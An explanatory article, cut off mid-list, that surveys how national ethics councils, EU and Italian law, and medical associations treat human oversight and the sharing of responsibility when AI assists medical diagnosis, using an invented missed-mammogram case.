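# Human oversight and responsibility when AI assists medical decisions: the positions of national ethics bodies

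## Ethics councils, decision support and the words of the debate

Human oversight of medical artificial intelligence (AI) means the arrangements that let people understand, check, override or stop a computer system that helps diagnose or treat patients. Medical AI is mostly machine learning, which is software that builds a statistical model from many past cases, such as X-rays labelled by radiologists, and applies it to new ones. Hospitals use it to read scans, sort emergency patients by urgency and adjust treatment. Patients are sometimes harmed because the software errs or a doctor misuses it. Someone then has to answer for the harm, but few existing rules on medical error were written with machine learning in mind. National ethics councils in several countries have given advice on this problem.

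### What an ethics council is

A national ethics council is a standing body, usually set up by law or government, that gives non-binding advice on ethical questions in medicine and science. Its members tend to be doctors, lawyers, philosophers and scientists. Italy's Comitato Nazionale per la Bioetica is a fair example. A prime-ministerial decree of 28 March 1990 created it to advise government and parliament and to inform the public, according to its register of opinions, *Pareri e risposte* (2026). By May 2026 it had issued 144 opinions, 26 motions and 10 replies to questions, several of them from ministries. Five institutions have a seat by right, including the national health institute and the federation of the medical orders.

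Other countries set up their councils differently. A 2007 statute governs Germany's council, and the president of the federal parliament appoints its 26 members, half of them proposed by parliament and half by the government. President François Mitterrand created the French council by decree in 1983. Portugal's council works alongside parliament, and a 2007 law on biomedical research created Spain's.

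None of these bodies can make a rule, fine a hospital or discipline a doctor. Their founding acts give them an advisory role, and binding decisions on contested moral questions stay with parliaments, which voters can replace. Councils rely on access and a reputation for careful argument, and joint opinions can add to both. The Portuguese, Spanish and Italian councils wrote in *Liability in AI-Driven Healthcare* (2026) that an opinion they produce together is more representative and carries more weight with state authorities. That text began when Stefano Semplici, a member of the Italian council, heard a lecture by Inês Godinho, a member of the Portuguese council. Five rapporteurs drafted it, and the full membership of each council then had to examine the draft.

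Advice can still become law, and France is the clearest case. Its general ethics council, the CCNE, published Opinion 129 in September 2018 to contribute to the revision of the country's bioethics law. The revised law, of 2 August 2021, contains an article on medical devices that learn from large data sets. It covers what health professionals must know about such a device, patients' access to the results, and the developer's ability to explain how the device works. Meanwhile the prime minister had asked the CNPEN, France's council for digital ethics, for an opinion on AI in diagnosis. The two councils replied jointly in *Medical Diagnosis and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They report that the World Health Organization (WHO) had taken up the French idea of a "human guarantee", under which people supervise a medical AI throughout its use. The councils also took wording from draft European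 law, choosing the term "human control" to match it.

Three other kinds of body also take positions on medical AI, and readers easily confuse them with the councils. A medical association represents doctors. The World Medical Association, for instance, adopted a statement in October 2025 that keeps the physician as final decision-maker, a position that concerns its members' standing as well as medicine. A professional regulator keeps the register of people who may practise and can suspend or remove them. A hospital or regional ethics committee advises on individual patients or vets research. One such committee, in Umbria, put a question to the Italian national council, which replied in 2024. These roles can overlap. Italy's medical orders both represent and discipline doctors, and their federation also sits on the national council.

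### From a mark on an image to a decision

According to CCNE and CNPEN, AI can be used to sort patients before they see a doctor, to help with diagnosis (especially when it involves images) and to monitor people already under treatment. How much of the decision the software takes over matters more for oversight than the stage at which it is used.

Decision support is AI that gives a clinician a finding, score or recommendation and leaves the decision to the clinician. Breast-imaging programs, such as the one sold by the French company Therapixel, mark suspicious areas on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and a radiologist reads the image and writes the report. Other software goes further and recommends a treatment. Advisor Pro, from the company DreaMed Diabetes, analyses glucose readings and insulin-pump data and proposes new dose settings, which a clinician accepts, changes or rejects.

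Software can also act alone. LumineticsCore, which the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in 2018 under its earlier name IDx-DR, examines photographs of the retina in adults with diabetes. It reports whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist, and no clinician interprets the photographs first. This is substitution, in which AI carries out a clinical task or takes a decision with no clinician deciding in the individual case. Whether software supports or replaces a clinician depends at least as much on how a hospital organises its work as on the code. If a hospital lets its mammography software clear images that no radiologist then opens, the software becomes a substitute rather than a support tool, even though its code is unchanged.

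In all these cases the output is based on a probability. An image-reading system typically computes a score for how likely a lesion is to be cancer and flags the image when the score passes a threshold. Its sensitivity is the share of real cancers it flags, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it correctly clears. For a given system, lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. In 2022, CCNE and CNPEN reported detection accuracy close to 95% for image-reading systems in cancer care, but warned that high sensitivity may come with lower specificity. They added that comparisons with radiologists working alone were not yet systematic.

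Suppose that 10,000 women have a mammogram, 60 of them have breast cancer, and the software has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each. It flags 54 of the women with cancer and 994 healthy women, so about 19 flags in 20 are false alarms. It clears 8,952 women, of whom 6 have cancer, or roughly one in 1,500. A radiologist who uses this system for a year will correctly learn that an all-clear is nearly always right and that a flag is usually wrong. The radiologist may then miss a cancer by trusting a wrong all-clear or dismissing a correct flag.

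### Responsibility, accountability, liability

The councils' arguments depend on distinguishing responsibility, liability and accountability, which everyday English treats as near-synonyms. The Portuguese, Spanish and Italian councils make the distinction explicitly. Responsibility is the moral duty to act well and to answer for what one does. It covers future as well as past actions, so a radiologist is responsible for reading the next image with care. Liability is the legal obligation to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. Accountability falls between the two. It means answering for the results of one's actions afterwards, whether or not the law requires it, as when a radiologist explains a missed tumour to colleagues at a review meeting.

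A council that assigns "responsibility" to the doctor leaves open who should pay for any harm. A hospital may have to pay even though none of its staff behaved badly, and a doctor who acted wrongly may owe nothing because the patient was lucky enough to escape injury.

Translation makes it harder to tell moral responsibility from legal responsibility. Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese each have one ordinary word for both (*responsabilità*, *responsabilité*, *responsabilidad*, *responsabilidade*), while German separates *Verantwortung* (responsibility) from *Haftung* (legal liability). Anyone translating an opinion from one of those four languages into English has to choose between the two senses, and the choice can make a moral claim look like a legal rule.

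Many people build, sell, buy and use a medical AI, and the three councils fear that the harder it is to establish what each of them was obliged to do, the worse off the most vulnerable patients will be. They call this a gap. They also warn of the opposite problem, a "liability overflow", in which doctors who face too much legal exposure may refuse to use systems that would help their patients.

### Who watches, and when

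In 2019, an expert group of the European Commission popularised the English labels for three common forms of human oversight. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision, which in a clinic usually means approving each output before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. With a human in command, people consider the system's wider effects on patients and staff and decide whether, when and how to use it.

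One hospital can have all three forms of oversight at once. The radiologist who signs each report is in the loop. A head of department who tracks how often the software flags images, and investigates when the rate jumps, is on the loop. The managers who buy the system, restrict it to certain patients or withdraw it are in command. The radiologist's signature is the strictest form only if the radiologist has really looked at the images. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, give reason to doubt this. For this reason, the Portuguese, Spanish and Italian councils want a "human-in-the-reasoning", a clinician who can examine and challenge the grounds of an output, and the French human guarantee adds periodic collective review to the doctor's check.

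### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, dates from 2024. For systems that it classes as high-risk it turns oversight from advice into a legal requirement. A medical AI falls into this class if device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale, as is the case for software that reads mammograms. The rule on oversight is Article 14, and it falls first on the "provider", in medicine usually the manufacturer, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. In the 2024 text, the person in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

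- understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it with a stop button or something similar.

The 2021 draft, which CCNE and CNPEN reprinted in their opinion, required the overseer to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations. The legislators ultimately required only a proper understanding of the relevant ones. This was probably wise, since even the makers of a large neural network cannot fully trace how it reaches a score.

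The list describes abilities and does not oblige a doctor to look at every image. A hospital whose staff monitor an autonomous system and can stop it might satisfy all five points. Article 14 requires human confirmation of each result only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily traits, where two people must confirm a match. The view that a doctor must take every decision therefore goes further than Article 14. Article 26 separately requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

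None of this binds anyone in medicine yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The high-risk rules, including Articles 14 and 26, will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. A model lawfully on the market before that date is exempt unless its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but how much this helps patients will depend on whether public hospitals count as public authorities. Providers and users of AI already have a weaker duty to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", although the amended text no longer requires them to ensure a sufficient level of it.

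The amendment also lets the European Commission limit particular requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where product law already protects people at least as well. The Commission must specify where it will do so by 2 August 2027. These articles include the oversight design rule in Article 14, but not the hospital's duty under Article 26 to appoint competent overseers.

A more drastic change is still pending. Medical devices are covered by Section A of the Act's first annex, so the high-risk rules apply to them directly. For products in Section B, the requirements reach manufacturers only through the product law itself. Parliament's amendments of 26 March 2026, summarised in IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*, would have moved the Section A laws, including those on devices, to Section B, but the final regulation moved only machinery. But the Commission had already proposed a separate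 reform of device law on 16 December 2025. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that this reform would take AI devices out of the high-risk requirements. Parliament's public health committee backed its own version on 3 December 2026 by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The full Parliament is expected to vote in its session of 14 to 17 December, before negotiations with the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

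People who know the field disagree about how much the move would matter. The health commissioner, Olivér Várhelyi, defended it in October as a gain in legal clarity and coherence, according to Calea Europeană's *Comisarul european pentru sănătate*. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that certify devices, argued in *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that the spring version would have changed little for developers, because the same requirements would have reappeared in device law. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected to that version because the safeguards would depend on later Commission acts, with no guarantee of their timing or scope, while hospitals were already using the systems. The same objection applies to the committee's text, which leaves AI rules for devices to later Commission acts, although the committee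 also wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. Much would depend on whether the final law sets a deadline. The legislators set one for machinery, where the replacement rules must apply by 2 August 2028.

### The missed cancer

An invented case lets us compare the councils' positions. A woman of 56 has a screening mammogram at a public hospital in the European Union. The hospital uses a certified AI system that marks each image as clear or flags a suspicious area. One radiologist reads the image with the AI's result on the screen and decides not to call her back. (Many screening programmes use two readers, but this case has one for simplicity.) A year later she has breast cancer, and specialists who re-examine the old mammogram can see the lesion.

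In Version A, the AI marked the image clear and the radiologist agreed. In Version B, the AI flagged the lesion and the radiologist overrode it.

The fact that specialists can now see the lesion does not prove negligence, because they know where to look. The legal test is the standard of care, meaning what a competent clinician should have done in the circumstances at the time. The French opinion applies to the case only by extension, because CCNE and CNPEN dealt with the relationship between patient and doctor and left population screening to later work. If the mammogram took place in 2026, the woman cannot rely on Article 14.

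Four parties might bear some of the responsibility. "Regulator" here means both the certifying body, often a private company designated by a state, and the national authority that supervises devices on the market.

| Possible bearer | What they controlled | Version A: AI clears, radiologist agrees | Version B: AI flags, radiologist overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | The reading and the decision to call her back | Would a competent colleague have seen the lesion unaided? | What were the grounds for rejecting the flag? |
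| Hospital | Choice of system, training, workload, procedures | Did staff have time for a real reading? | Did disagreement with the AI trigger a second opinion? |
| Manufacturer | Design, training data, threshold, instructions | Why did a visible cancer score below the threshold? | Did so many false alarms teach doctors to ignore flags? |
| Regulator | Certification and supervision | Did anyone test the system on cancers like this one? | Did anyone act on reports of excessive false alarms? |

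The Portuguese, Spanish and Italian councils, drawing on a 2022 study for the European Parliament, point out that it is hard to tell whether an AI-related error came from the algorithm, the data behind it or the way clinicians used it. The two versions also leave different evidence. In Version B, the hospital's records show that a named doctor rejected a correct warning, and a lawyer will find this quickly. In Version A, they show that the doctor and the AI agreed, and the entry would be the same whether the radiologist had studied the image for two minutes or glanced at the word "clear" and moved on.

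## Italy and the medical profession: the doctor decides

In both versions of the missed-cancer case, a radiologist made the decision. Italy's national bioethics committee wants a doctor to make every clinical decision. Most bodies that represent or regulate doctors agree, though some would make exceptions for simple tasks.

### Why a doctor should decide

Patients can seldom check a diagnosis, so they rely on a doctor who knows more than they do. This is reasonable partly because the doctor has to explain the decision to them and can lose a licence over a careless one. *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* found that patients consistently wanted an identifiable human to make the decision. The doctors interviewed accepted that role, even for systems they did not fully control. The researchers add that how they framed responsibility may partly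 explain why the answers centred on the doctor.

Software cannot fill this role. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy*, an article on AI in gastroenterology, gives the usual reason: AI has no moral agency or intentions, so it cannot take responsibility for the consequences of its output. The Medical Council of New Zealand, in *Guidance on using artificial intelligence AI in patient care* (2026), adds that a doctor's registration and practising certificate belong to one individual, who cannot transfer them to an AI system. Disciplinary panels also cannot summon a program, although its manufacturer can withdraw it if it is faulty.

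A critic may reply that this argument shows only that some human being must answer for the decision, and that a hospital or a manufacturer could do so. A defender of the doctor's role then has to add that answering for a decision means giving the reasons for it, and that only someone who has considered the patient has reasons that concern her. A hospital director can explain why the hospital bought the software, but can only cite the patient's score to explain why the hospital sent her home.

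Doctors also have to consider the patient's circumstances. The Italian Committee for Bioethics, in *Artificial Intelligence and Medicine* (2020), observed that each patient is ill in their own way and that good care often means departing from a protocol. Software compares a patient with records of similar people, so it can fail on a case unlike any in its training data. Suppose a mammography system gives two women the same score, but one has an old surgical scar at the suspicious spot and the other has felt a lump there. A doctor who knows this will treat them differently. A doctor can also find out what the patient wants, which may determine whether a major operation makes sense for an 85-year-old.

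The Italian committee applies its rule to both treatment and screening, but the argument from circumstances is strongest when someone has to choose a treatment. It is weaker in screening, where the radiologist often never meets the woman and may have little more information than the software.

### The Italian opinions of 2020 and 2026

Giuseppe Conte, then prime minister, requested the 2020 opinion. The bioethics committee wrote it with the advisory body for biosafety and biotechnology and adopted it unanimously on 29 May 2020. The members were happy for machines to take over repetitive, dangerous or exhausting work. In diagnosis and treatment, they limited AI to an advisory role and left every final decision to the doctor. They feared deskilling, in which doctors lose clinical skill by relying on a machine, and pointed to airline pilots, who train often on simulators because cockpit automation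 can dull their attention.

The Italian Committee for Bioethics also asked what should happen when AI performs better than the doctor. It granted that this is technically possible in some circumstances and warned against delegating decisions, but left the question unresolved. Elsewhere in the same opinion, it wanted the health service to accept an AI product only if controlled trials had shown that it did better than groups of competent doctors. It treated speed as a possible part of performance, so a system might qualify by matching the doctors and working much faster. Doctors could then overrule a system that had outperformed doctors in trials. This apparently odd arrangement can be defended, because trials compare averages, and a doctor who does worse on average may still catch particular errors that the software makes. The committee left open the empirical question of whether doctors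 do catch such errors.

The 2020 opinion mostly listed who might be liable: the designer, the software vendor, the owner, the doctor and third parties. The members found it far from obvious who should ultimately be liable, and asked parliament to update the law.

The Comitato Nazionale per la Bioetica returned to the subject on 27 February 2026 in *Relazione di cura, consenso informato e responsabilità nell’era dell’intelligenza artificiale*. It did so because in under five years AI had gone from use by specialists in a few sectors to everyday use by ordinary citizens. Before writing, the committee heard from a law professor, an engineer, an official of the national health institute and two judges of the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest ordinary court. It kept its central position that the medical act is always a human act and that AI supplies data, not decisions.

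That formula is too simple. In the body of the opinion, the committee itself lists suggestions among the things an algorithm supplies. When a mammography system marks an image "clear", it applies a threshold that someone at the manufacturer chose by weighing missed cancers against false alarms. Part of the decision was therefore built into the software before the radiologist saw the image.

In the new part of its 2026 opinion, the Comitato Nazionale per la Bioetica rejects the idea that responsibility inevitably falls on the individual professional, and calls responsibility "relational and distributed". It says responsibility arises from the interaction of the doctor's choices, the organisation of the work, the tools the hospital provides and the quality of the technology. It also says designers must answer for the consequences of their products. The European AI Act does not settle medical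 liability, so the committee wants a law that divides it in a balanced way among developers, software producers, health facilities and doctors. The committee mentions, without endorsing, the idea of making machines themselves legally liable, backed by compulsory insurance or a fund that manufacturers pay into.

### Two kinds of responsibility and two dangers

The committee separates ethical from legal responsibility, which is close to the distinction between responsibility and liability. It describes ethical responsibility as the doctor's duty to direct technology towards the good of the whole person, and to preserve clinical judgement and the quality of the relationship with the patient. A use of AI can therefore be ethically doubtful even if it is lawful and harms nobody. For example, a radiologist who only glances at a hundred all-clears from an AI system before signing them has failed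 the patients, even if every result is correct and no patient has a legal claim.

The distinction between legal and ethical responsibility matters because fear of the first can damage the second. The committee describes two opposite ways in which doctors may go wrong. One is defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests or avoid risks mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Doctors who expect to be held liable for the algorithm's mistakes may order unnecessary examinations, which lengthen waiting lists and raise costs. The other is uncritical delegation, in which doctors leave to AI what they should judge themselves. The committee considers the gravest risk to be that doctors will use AI as a formal justification for their decisions or to avoid responsibility.

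In the invented screening group of 10,000 women, radiologists who recalled everyone with a flag would call back 1,048, nearly all of them healthy. Those who accepted every all-clear would miss a few cancers. A rule that punishes doctors only for ignoring a flag encourages unnecessary recalls and gives doctors no reason to re-examine an all-clear.

Doctors who sincerely hold the Italian position may still come to delegate decisions to AI without choosing to. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* reports interviews with German trainees in general practice, who firmly rejected handing clinical responsibility to AI. Some nevertheless admitted that its recommendations could subtly affect their own sense of responsibility.

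### The vote and Maurizio Mori's dissent

Twenty-four members approved the 2026 opinion at the plenary session, and seven absent members later added their support. Silvio Garattini, a pharmacologist who helped coordinate the 2020 opinion, abstained. Neither the opinion nor the press release (Comitato Nazionale per la Bioetica, 2026) gives his reasons. The delegate of the doctors' federation, who has no vote, endorsed the text.

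Maurizio Mori, a philosopher, joined the near-unanimous vote in favour but attached a note criticising the committee's view of AI. He objects to its description of AI as "a revolution to be governed", because he thinks revolutions develop by their own force. People once expected steamships, trains and cars to supplement travel by wind and animals, but the new vehicles replaced it. Mori thinks the committee treats AI as just an improved tool, like a better screwdriver, when it brings thought under technical control, as earlier revolutions did with inorganic and organic nature. He therefore regards sentences such as "the doctor remains responsible" as exhortations. He offers no alternative because he thinks reliable forecasts are difficult, perhaps impossible.

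Mori has found a weakness in the committee's position, which tells doctors to stay vigilant and calls for training but does not explain how a radiologist with a full list will find the time. His analogy with steamships is less convincing. Steamships took over because shipowners were free to buy them, whereas a state can forbid a hospital to act on an AI's output without a doctor, and Italy had made such a rule five months before the vote.

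### Article 7 of Law 132/2025

Italy's general law on AI, *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025), took effect on 10 October 2025. Under Article 7(5), AI systems in health care support prevention, diagnosis, treatment and the choice of therapy, and the decision always rests with "those who practise the medical profession". Article 7 also prohibits discriminatory criteria for access to care, gives people a right to know that AI is in use, and requires regular checks and updates of the systems and their data.

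The phrase "medical profession" most naturally means doctors. Article 10, which sets up a national AI platform for health care, mentions health professionals and doctors separately and provides for non-binding suggestions to both. The national federation of the medical orders (FNOMCeO) noticed the point, and its *Comunicazione n. 92* (2025) sent the law to provincial presidents under the heading "Article 7, medical act", although the official heading concerns the use of AI in health care and disability.

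Article 7 does not define a decision. If a head of radiology orders the hospital to send a normal result for every image below a certain score, that order could count as a doctor's decision, even though it covers a whole category and was made before seeing any of the women. The word "always" makes this reading less likely but does not quite rule it out. The article also contains no penalty or rule on compensation. Article 3(5) states that the law creates no obligations for AI systems beyond those in the AI Act, which does not require a doctor to confirm each result. Article 7 is therefore probably best read as a rule about what doctors and hospitals do with an output, rather than about how manufacturers design the system, though a court may eventually have to confirm this. *Intelligenza artificiale e diritto del lavoro*, a commentary on the law's employment provisions, describes the whole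 statute as still largely programmatic and dependent on implementing decrees.

### What the profession's own bodies require

The World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national medical associations, sets the strictest requirement for review. Its *Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) sets out a principle called "physician-in-the-loop", under which a licensed physician, not any other user, must review every AI output before it affects care and keep final authority over it. Yet the preamble allows AI to perform specific, well-defined tasks independently, as long as humans remain accountable. The WMA does not explain how this is compatible with a physician reviewing every output.

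The association is also unusually open about preferring the term "augmented intelligence" partly because it helps doctors lobby policymakers more effectively. It opposes making the use of AI a condition of licensing or reimbursement, and wants to stop employers from using data that AI collects about doctors to penalise them. Some of these demands also protect patients, because doctors are freer to correct the software if nobody can punish them for disagreeing with it. But agreement among medical associations is weak evidence that doctors should decide, since these associations would probably say so anyway.

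Regulators have less stake in doctors' status, though doctors often sit on them. The Irish Medical Council, which registers and disciplines doctors, published a statement on 21 October 2025. According to William Fry's *Medical Council Publishes Statement on Use of AI in Clinical Decision-Making*, the Council tells doctors to assess AI recommendations critically, treat their own reasoning as the final authority and keep full records. Jantze Cotter, one of its executives, told The Irish Times (*AI use by doctors brings ‘significant’ challenges, says Medical Council*, 2025) that errors involving AI fall under the same professional and legal standards as errors with any other clinical tool. This approach is simple and predictable, but it works less well for software whose reasoning a doctor cannot inspect, since other clinical tools rarely recommend a conclusion.

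Brazil has gone furthest in detail. Its Federal Council of Medicine, CFM (2026), adopted Resolution 2,454/2026 on 11 February, and doctors who breach it face professional sanctions. AMB's *Inteligência Artificial na Medicina* (2026), a guide from the Brazilian Medical Association, calls it the country's first rule devoted entirely to AI in medical practice. It has applied since August, including to systems already in use. Its main provisions on the doctor's role are these:

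- The doctor makes every decision on diagnosis, prognosis and prescription, and may accept or reject the AI's suggestion.
- The doctor may refuse a system that lacks proper scientific validation, or switch off one that seems unsuitable, and answers for that choice.
- Nobody may penalise a doctor for departing from the AI's advice if the doctor followed technical and ethical standards.
- Institutions may not impose targets that subordinate doctors' conduct.
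- The doctor must record the use of AI in the patient's notes, and may not leave it to AI to communicate a diagnosis without human mediation.

The ban on targets addresses the pressure that an employer can put on a doctor who is formally free to decide, which the Italian committee mentions only in general terms. It is less clear whether the council can enforce the ban against hospitals. *CFM regulates the use of artificial intelligence in medical applications*, by the law firm Machado Meyer, questions the council's authority over the development, governance and oversight of AI.

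The American College of Physicians, which has 163,000 members in internal medicine, presented its own ethics paper in *New ACP paper addresses ethical use of AI in medical practice* (2026). The college also wants AI to support the physician's independent judgement. But according to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026), it would allow AI to act autonomously in rare cases, for low-risk, low-complexity decisions, provided that a clinician can always step in. It treats deskilling as an ethical matter because doctors who lose their skills can no longer catch the AI's errors. It also warns employers against using the time that AI saves to make doctors see more patients.

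### What a patient must be told

If doctors should decide because patients trust them, patients need to know what part AI plays in their treatment. The 2020 Italian opinion already described informing patients as an ethical and legal duty. It recommended that the consent form specify whether a treatment comes from a machine alone or from a machine under human supervision, and that patients who resist the technology be offered alternatives.

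In 2026 the Comitato Nazionale per la Bioetica distinguished two uses. When AI supports a diagnosis, the patient must give specific consent, because the technology enters into the clinical decision. When AI supplements or monitors a treatment, consent covers the treatment as a whole. In both cases the doctor must tell the patient three things in clear language:

- that an AI system is in use;
- what role it plays in reaching the diagnosis or recommendation;
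- that its results are probabilities and can be wrong.

Specific consent goes beyond Law 132/2025, which creates only a right to information. The committee admits that consent forms are often already too long or unclear, and it lets doctors adapt the explanation to the patient as long as they do not limit the patient's right to know.

French law also requires that patients be informed, but not that they give separate consent. Under the 2021 bioethics law, a health professional who decides to use a device trained on large data sets must make sure that the patient knows about it and, where relevant, is told the resulting interpretation. In its 2023 report on humans and machines, the German Ethics Council calls for high standards of patient information when hospitals collect, process and share health data. German civil law already requires doctors to explain whatever is material to consent,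 but has no special rule for AI.

The WMA is more doubtful about how much patients can follow. Where full technical understanding is impractical, it accepts "consent for governance", in which patients place justified trust in doctors, institutions and regulators to protect their rights and safety. The Italian committee cites this as "consent by governance" and uses it mainly for health data, especially their reuse. The committee also insists that such oversight supplements individual consent. The WMA applies the idea to informed consent generally, which is riskier. A patient does not need to understand a neural network to understand that a program read her scan and can miss cancers, and trust in institutions should not replace telling her this.

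| Source | What the patient should learn | Consent or refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Comitato Nazionale per la Bioetica, 2026 | Use of AI, its role, its fallibility | Specific consent when AI supports diagnosis |
| Gazzetta Ufficiale, Law 132/2025 | Use of AI | No separate consent in Article 7 |
| French bioethics law, 2021 | Use of AI and, where relevant, the resulting interpretation | No separate consent |
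| WMA, 2025 | Role of AI where possible, limits, potential for error | Refusal and a human-only assessment where feasible |
| CFM, 2026 | Any use of AI, with an explanation that the doctor decides | Informed refusal |

When a hospital has built AI so deeply into its systems that patients cannot refuse it, the WMA asks for the patient's data to remain anonymous and untraceable. This addresses concerns about privacy but doesn't help a patient who thinks the software will misread her scan.

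Regulators elsewhere vary how much doctors should explain according to how the AI is used. The Irish Times reports that the Irish council does not expect doctors to give technical details when software helps them interpret images, but expects a fuller explanation when they use AI to record consultations, because that affects the patient's personal data. Under the Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care*, a simple statement is enough for low-risk AI, but doctors need informed consent in certain situations. The American college leans towards disclosure while AI is still new and the public is uneasy about it.

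Mori objects most sharply to his colleagues' position on consent. They had written that consent is not the only basis for medical treatment, citing emergencies and parents who refuse proportionate treatment for a child. They had also listed the doctor's professional autonomy among the priorities to protect. Mori replies that Law 219 of 2017 bases the care relationship on informed consent alone. He suspects that "relational autonomy", the committee's view that a person's autonomy grows or shrinks with relationships and context, would let the context of care outweigh the patient's will. He asks whom doctors must protect the patient from, and whether it is from herself.

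He overstates the conflict. The same paragraph of the 2017 law describes consent as the point where the patient's autonomy meets the doctor's competence, professional autonomy and responsibility. The committee's examples concern children and emergencies, where the patient may be unable to consent. Still, his note corrects a misunderstanding that the phrase "the doctor decides" can cause. Italian law gives the decision to the doctor rather than the machine, but a competent adult can refuse what the doctor recommends.

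### One decision, several people responsible

The Italian committee wants the doctor alone to decide and several parties to be responsible. These demands are compatible in principle. If a bus's brakes fail, the garage that serviced them may be to blame, even though the driver alone decides when to brake.

The profession's texts are less precise. The WMA states that final responsibility and accountability must always lie with the physician, but later says that accountability should be shared in proportion to each party's role instead of falling on a single actor. The Italian distinction can reconcile these passages if the first concerns the doctor's moral duty and the second concerns liability. However, the WMA uses "accountability" in both, so a hospital's lawyer could cite the first to argue that the doctor is liable.

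Under Article 7 of Brazil's resolution, doctors remain fully responsible, in professional ethics, for medical acts they perform with AI. Article 3 protects them from undue liability for failures attributable exclusively to the AI, if they can show diligent, critical and ethical use. But doctors must critically assess the AI's output, so a wrong output normally reaches the patient only after a doctor has accepted it. Anyone who wants to blame the doctor can then argue that the failure was not exclusively the AI's. The protection seems secure only where a competent doctor would have missed the error even after a proper review.

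*A Chinese Expert Consensus on the Artificial Intelligence Proficiency of Medical Students* divides responsibility more clearly. It bases the doctor's responsibility on two powers, the professional review of AI content and the final signature. A doctor who neglects the review bears primary responsibility for any resulting malpractice, while errors from design flaws or fabricated data are treated separately. This division works when an error has one cause, but a missed cancer may result from both a poor threshold and a hasty reading, and someone must then apportion the blame.

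One doctor interviewed for *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* suggested that a company whose findings enter a medical report should share responsibility for the outcome. Others insisted on having the final say.

Leaving the decision to the doctor alone while sharing responsibility is therefore coherent, but the arrangement is easily undermined. The more thorough a review the rules demand of the doctor, the more easily a hospital or manufacturer can say that the doctor should have caught the mistake. Sharing responsibility will have little effect unless the law holds hospitals and manufacturers to their own duties, such as providing enough time for a reading or testing the software on the right patients, and can find them liable without first clearing the doctor. The Italian committee asked for responsibility to be better distributed but did not propose how.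 It took up the matter again three months later with its Portuguese and Spanish counterparts.

### The missed cancer under the Italian position

Suppose the woman had her mammogram at an Italian hospital in 2026. In Version A, where the AI cleared the image and the radiologist agreed, the radiologist cannot claim that the software decided, because under Article 7(5) the decision was a doctor's. If the radiologist barely looked at the image, that is an ethical failure, and would be even if the woman had been healthy. Liability still depends on the standard of care. The committee's idea of distributed responsibility also includes the hospital and the manufacturer, but the 2026 opinion contains no method for a court to divide the compensation among them.

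In Version B, where the radiologist overrode a correct flag, Article 7 protects the radiologist's freedom to disagree but does not protect a poorly reasoned decision. Most flags are false alarms, so radiologists routinely reject them. A radiologist who wrote that the marked area matched a scar, unchanged for five years, would have a respectable defence even though the judgement turned out wrong. One who wrote nothing would have a much weaker defence. The Medical Council of New Zealand asks doctors to write such a note when they depart from an AI recommendation and the departure has significant implications for care.

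The woman should also have been told that AI would help read her mammogram, what it would do and that it could be wrong. In the committee's view, she should have given specific consent, and the most practical time was when she accepted the invitation to screening, since she may never have met the radiologist. If nobody told her about the AI, the hospital infringed her right to information under Article 7(3). That infringement would seldom explain the missed cancer. In Version A, the same radiologist might have overlooked the lesion without the software, and in Version B, refusing the AI would have removed the only correct warning.

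## France: human control as a shared procedure

The Italian committee relies on one doctor staying vigilant, which is hard through a long list of images. Under the human guarantee (*garantie humaine*) in French advice, a doctor still checks the output for each patient, but clinicians, patients' representatives and the manufacturer also review a set of cases together later. The group might notice that a radiologist tends to overlook one kind of tumour, a habit the radiologist would probably never notice alone.

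### From Ethik-IA to Opinions 129 and 130

David Gruson promoted the idea through Ethik-IA, an initiative on the ethics of AI. In 2018 CCNE, the general ethics council, set up a working group on AI and robotics. Its joint leaders were Claude Kirchner and the person who later spoke for Ethik-IA at a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. That speaker told the deputies that much of the digital part of Opinion 129 came from the group's conclusions.

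*Éthique et intelligence artificielle en santé, pour une régulation positive* (Gruson, 2018) presented the guarantee as a way to let digital innovation spread while respecting ethical values. Gruson welcomed the council's recognition of the concept, which leaves professionals and patients wide room for initiative. That freedom helps explain why the procedure has so few fixed rules.

In Opinion 130, of May 2019, CCNE extended the guarantee to software development. CCNE and CNPEN later quoted the three things it wanted people to check: whether the training data are suitable and of good quality, whether the type of algorithm fits the question, and whether the results remain valid on an independent set of data. The last check matters for mammography because software can learn features specific to one hospital's machines and then fail at another hospital.

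### What the 2021 law requires and omits

The words "human guarantee" appear in the explanatory memorandum and the impact study of the bioethics bill. They dropped out of the law itself while the two chambers were passing the bill back and forth. Article 17 of the law of 2 August 2021 created Article L. 4001-3 of the public health code, which applies when a health professional uses a medical device whose algorithm learned from large data sets. It creates three duties:

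- The professional who decides to use the device must inform the patient.
- The other professionals concerned must know that the device is in use, and must have access to the patient data it processed and to its results.
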